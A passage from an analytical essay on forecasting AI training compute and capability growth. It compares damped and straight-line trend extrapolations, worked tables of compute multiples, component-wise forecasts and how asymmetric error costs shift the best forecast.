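All these checks use a few hand-picked dates. A proper test would use a rolling hindcast, as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs, to compare damped and undamped forecasts from many past dates. Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI.

In the closest study, from April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of AI capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a given date, predicted the later ones, then added another observation and repeated the process. It scored the curves mainly on their error over the next six months.

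On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI notes that the three measures with a speed-up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well. WeirdML also gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training for.

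This is good evidence that a single straight line was too slow for several measures. It doesn't test damping, because the straight line was the slowest of the eight curves and the curved ones could bend only upward. The pair of lines that did best also could not have been used to predict reasoning models before any existed.

A test of damping could use the same procedure with a different set of forecasts. At each past date, say every six months from 2014 for compute and from 2023 for capability, it would take these steps:

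1. Use only the models released by then, with their scores as first published where those survive.
2. Estimate the level and slope by a rule fixed in advance, once from the full record and once from the last two or three years.
3. Forecast six months, one year, two years and three years ahead with φ at 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and also with half the slope held constant.
4. Compare each forecast with the best model at the target date, and record both the size and the direction of the error.

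The forecasts would overlap, as Farmer and Lafond's did, so their errors would need to be checked against simulated series with a known damping parameter φ. Forecasts of compute and capability would need to be scored separately, since growth slowed in one series and sped up in the other.

Damped and straight-line forecasts would probably tie over short horizons. At 14 ECI points a year, damping with φ = 0.9 lowers a one-year forecast by 1.4 points, well within the error of a single recent score. For compute growing 5x a year, it lowers the forecast by about 15%, far less than the typical error in a compute estimate for a closed model. At three years, the gaps widen to about eight points and a factor of 2.5, which are large enough to measure. But the ECI record since GPT-4 is long enough for only one non-overlapping three-year forecast, which would start with almost no history for estimating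 a slope.

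## How much to damp, toward what rate and over which horizon

A forecaster of training compute has to choose a starting slope, how fast it fades (set by φ), and the rate it fades toward. The arguments about damping mostly apply to different choices. Regression to the mean is a reason to lower the starting slope, especially when the record is short. Limits on money are a reason to expect a lower rate later. A possible break in the trend is a reason to set φ below 1, while momentum is a reason to keep it near 1 for the roughly two years that spending plans cover.

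One formula, applied on a log scale, covers all these choices:

forecast for h periods ahead = level + h × D + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × (slope ÷ (1 + λ) − D)

Here D is the long-run slope and λ shrinks the starting slope. If D and λ are both zero, this is the ordinary damped trend. *NOMADD* (2026), a method for updating machine-learning models as their data drift, uses φ and λ together, so a forecaster can shrink a slope, damp it, or both. Setting λ = 1 halves the slope, as Theta does.

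Damping toward a non-zero long-run slope D is also standard. R Documentation's *Semilocal Linear Trend* describes a model whose slope returns to D at a rate set by φ, and recommends it for long-term forecasts over a model whose slope follows a random walk. *Orbit* (2020), a forecasting package, adds a damped local trend to a global trend that does not fade.

### Four forecasts of one series

The table sets today's compute to 1 and recent growth to 5x a year. The damped forecasts use a yearly φ of 0.9. Growth fades to zero in one and to 1.35x a year in the other, the rate that price-performance alone would give. The shrunken slope is 3.57x a year, which is 5x divided by the 1.4x that longer training runs have contributed.

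| Forecast | Starting growth | Long-run growth | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5x | 5x | 25 | 3,125 | 9.8 million |
| Shrunken slope | 3.57x | 3.57x | 13 | 580 | 340,000 |
| Damped toward price-performance | 5x | 1.35x | 17 | 560 | 43,000 |
| Damped to zero growth | 5x | none | 16 | 377 | 12,500 |

The highest forecast is twice the lowest after two years, eight times the lowest after five, and 780 times the lowest after ten.

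Over two years, the choice between a damped and a straight-line forecast matters less than other uncertainties. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for the yearly growth rate, so a straight-line forecast could give 16x to 36x growth over the two years. The starting level is even less certain. If the trend continued after Grok 4, the largest training run of November 2026 was about 8.5 times bigger than Grok 4's, but no published figures confirm this.

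Shrinking the slope and damping toward the growth rate of price-performance give almost the same forecast at five years. At ten years the forecasts differ by a factor of eight, because growth in the damped one has slowed to 2.1x a year while the shrunken slope stays at 3.57x.

The long-run rate matters less at ten years than φ does. Epoch AI's newer estimate of price-performance growth, 1.49x a year since 2023, would raise the third forecast from 43,000x to 65,000x, while lowering φ to 0.8 would cut it to about 2,200x. The newer estimate covers a short and uneven period. Price-performance hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

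Gardner's objection to damping toward a long-term trend applies less to this floor than to the pre-2010 growth rate, a past average that may reflect conditions that no longer exist. Improving price-performance is one reason compute is growing now, and it can keep raising compute even if spending stops growing.

### Forecasting the parts separately

Forecasters can treat each part of training compute differently. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with road deaths, which rise with the miles people drive and fall as cars and roads become safer. They advise forecasting miles driven and deaths per mile separately, then multiplying the results.

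Splitting a series into parts has improved forecasts when the parts push it in opposite directions. This supports splitting compute only indirectly, because the parts of compute all push it upward. But those parts differ in how long they can keep growing, so each can be damped by a different amount.

Price-performance grew 1.35x a year and run length 1.4x, so spending on the cluster must have grown about 2.65x a year to produce 5x in total. This is broadly consistent with Epoch AI's report that training costs grew 3.5x a year. If those costs count chips only for the duration of the run, they already include run length and would be expected to grow 2.65 times 1.4, or about 3.7x a year.

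| Part | Recent growth | Treatment | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the cluster | 2.65x | Damped, φ = 0.9 | 5.3 | 36 | 300 |
| Price-performance | 1.35x | Straight line | 1.8 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Run length | 1.4x | Held constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training compute (product) | 5x | | 9.6 | 160 | 6,000 |

This is the general formula with a starting growth rate of 3.57x and a long-run rate of 1.35x. The limit on run length shrinks the slope, the risk to spending damps it, and price-performance sets the long-run rate.

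Damping total compute to zero growth gives 16x, 377x and 12,500x. The component forecast is lower because run length stops contributing at once and the floor adds only a little each year. It overtakes the other forecast only in the sixteenth year. If run length instead keeps growing on trend until May 2027, Epoch AI's central date for reaching the limit, every product in the table rises by about a fifth.

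Splitting the total also shows what the forecast would cost. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle at $35 billion. Suppose today's largest training run uses a cluster worth a third of that. A 300-fold increase would bring the cost of one cluster to $3.5 trillion in ten years, about 3% of current world output. With φ = 0.8 for spending, the cost would be about $380 billion, and compute would grow 61x in five years and 650x in ten. The lower cost makes the stronger damping look more plausible at ten years, though φ = 0.9 might fit the next few years better.

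Data-centre construction offers a check on the near-term forecast. If training runs don't get longer, all the growth in training compute has to come from more powerful clusters. The component forecast with φ = 0.9 then implies that cluster computing power grows 3.2x in the first year, close to the 3.3x a year that Epoch AI finds for the largest data centre. But the next known increase is slower, at about 2.2x a year. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at the largest site in November 2026. Another site could set a higher record first, and developers can train across several sites, so this is only weak evidence that growth will slow sooner than forecast.

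The past growth rates of some parts are also more uncertain than others. In Epoch AI's breakdown, the speed of each chip grew between 1.36x and 1.48x a year (the 10th and 90th percentiles), and the number of chips per run grew between 1.5x and 1.91x. Compounded over ten years, the two ends of the first range differ by a factor of 2.3, and those of the second by a factor of 11. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from how many chips developers buy, which depends mainly on money.

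Whitfill and colleagues made a forecast of this kind for OpenAI, using the company's own spending projection instead of a damping factor. They forecast total research compute, so they did not need to account for run length. A company's projection includes information that a damping factor doesn't, such as signed contracts, but the company may have reasons to make it optimistic.

### Why the data hardly determine φ

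Epoch AI's database has more than 3,700 models, which is plenty for estimating a recent slope. It is much less useful for estimating φ, because models released in the same year depend on the same chips and investors. If φ is the yearly chance that the trend survives, the fifteen years of fast growth provide roughly fifteen observations, however many models developers released.

A forecaster could rule out every φ below 0.82 because those values would give the trend less than a 5% chance of lasting as long as it has. The remaining values would still give ten-year forecasts from 560 to 9.8 million times today's compute. With a two-year record, like that of METR's recent trend, the forecaster could rule out only values below 0.22 by the same standard.

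One disputed event can also change the estimate. If the slowdown that Epoch AI dates to about 2018 counts as a break, the best-fitting φ drops from 1 to 14/15, or about 0.93, and the ten-year forecast falls from 9.8 million to 75,000.

Growth in AI chip sales shows the same problem. A forecaster who fitted φ to the single drop after 2023 would get 0.51, while one who used only the period since 2024 might get 1. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

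Company plans narrow the range only slightly. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that OpenAI expected its data-centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. At 12 gigawatts, Epoch AI's example, capacity would grow 2.5x a year, down from 3x a year between 2023 and 2025. If growth faded steadily from 3x, capacity would reach 10 gigawatts with φ = 0.83, 12 gigawatts with 0.89 and 15 gigawatts with 0.96. Over ten years, a 5x-a-year compute trend would grow 760-fold if damped at 0.83 and 420,000-fold if damped at 0.96.

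### Averaging damped and straight-line forecasts

A forecaster who can't choose between two values of φ can average their forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues cite five studies in which combining different extrapolation methods reduced error by 4% to 24%, or 16% on average. They also cite a review of more than 200 papers that found equal weights usually did best. Armstrong and Collopy improved accuracy by using causal forces to set the weights, but that requires some evidence of how much more weight a cause justifies.

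The forecasts should be averaged in logs. Averaging those for φ = 1 and φ = 0.9 this way gives 20x after two years, 1,085x after five and 350,000x after ten. In ordinary units, the ten-year average would be 4.9 million x, half the straight-line forecast, because the damped forecast would have almost no influence.

Averaging the damped and straight-line forecasts equally in logs is the same as damping toward half the original slope. For a trend of 5x a year, growth eventually settles at 2.24x a year. With 81% of the weight on the damped forecast and 19% on the straight line, it settles at 1.35x a year, which reproduces the forecast damped toward price-performance. Anyone who averages the two is therefore choosing a long-run growth rate and should check that it is plausible.

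New data would shift the weights slowly. If someone starts with equal confidence in a trend that never breaks and one with a 10% chance of breaking each year (φ = 0.9), five more years of unbroken growth would raise their confidence in the first to only 63%.

Averaging the damped and straight-line forecasts protects against choosing the worse one, but the average is not always more accurate than the better one. In the hindcast from GPT-3 that used the 6.9x growth rate, the average would have been 1.9 times too high for GPT-4 and 3.2 times too high for Grok 4, while the damped forecast was within about 20% for both. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, averaging would not have corrected the error in the December 2024 forecasts, because both were too low.

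Gardner recommends running the damped trend first and using it as a benchmark for judgments about causes and horizons. Even if the benchmark is wrong, it makes disagreements between forecasts visible. For compute five years ahead, someone who forecasts 3,125x would have to explain why they expect eight times the damped forecast.

### When one kind of error costs more

The best single forecast also depends on who uses it. Suppose that forecasting too low is three times as bad for a user as forecasting too high by the same amount. Raising the forecast slightly then helps as long as the chance that the outcome lies above it is more than a third of the chance that it lies below. The best forecast is therefore the 75th percentile, where those chances are 25% and 75%. In general, if forecasting too low is r times as bad, the best forecast is the r/(r + 1) quantile. The same percentile is best whether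 errors are measured in FLOP or in logs.

The next table assumes that 5x growth has a 90% chance of continuing each year and otherwise drops to 1.35x. The last column shows the forecast damped toward the price-performance rate, which equals the average outcome in logs.

| Years ahead | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Damped forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 17 |
| 5 | 62 | 3,125 | 3,125 | 560 |
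| 10 | 280 | 52,000 | 9.8 million | 43,000 |

The trend has a 35% chance of lasting ten years, so the 75th percentile is still on the undamped path then and leaves it only after year thirteen. At ten years, the straight line is the best forecast for anyone who considers under-forecasting at least 1.9 times as bad as over-forecasting. These results depend on φ. With φ = 0.8, the 75th percentile leaves the undamped path after six years and reaches only 52,000x at ten.

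A safety planner preparing tests and safeguards for more capable models may well face losses of this kind. Preparing too early wastes some money and effort, but preparing too late may leave a dangerous model without safeguards. An investor in a data centre may have the opposite problem, since building for demand that never comes leaves idle chips and debt. If over-forecasting costs the investor three times as much as under-forecasting, the best forecast is the 25th percentile. The planner and the investor would both forecast 25x at two years, but their ten-year forecasts would differ by a factor of about 35,000, even though they assign the same probabilities.

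These roles do not determine how harmful each kind of forecast error is. A cloud company that loses customers whenever it runs short of chips may worry more about under-forecasting than its lenders do. In Gardner's study, the Navy could use the same damped-trend forecasts either to reduce its inventory or to cut the average delay in filling orders from 32 days to 26.

The planner and the investor would both learn more from the full distribution than from the damped line. The assumptions that put the line at 560x after five years also give a 59% chance of thousandfold growth within five years and a 73% chance within ten. A planner concerned about thousandfold growth who saw only the line might conclude that it is more than five years away. An investor who built for 560x would overlook the 27% chance that growth will be less than 100-fold, which would leave most of the capacity idle.

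A distribution can also include uncertainty about φ. If φ is equally likely to be 0.8, 0.9 or 1, growth has a 64% chance of continuing unbroken for five years and a 49% chance for ten, compared with 59% and 35% when φ is fixed at 0.9. The ten-year chance rises more because the possibility of a very durable trend has a larger effect over longer horizons. The spread should also include errors in the growth rate and the starting level.

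To forecast capability, a planner can work out where each of several compute paths would lead. Whitfill and colleagues released a web tool that converts any path of compute or spending into a path for METR's time horizon. The tool relies on their assumption that compute and the time horizon grow in proportion, so its results need a further margin of error.
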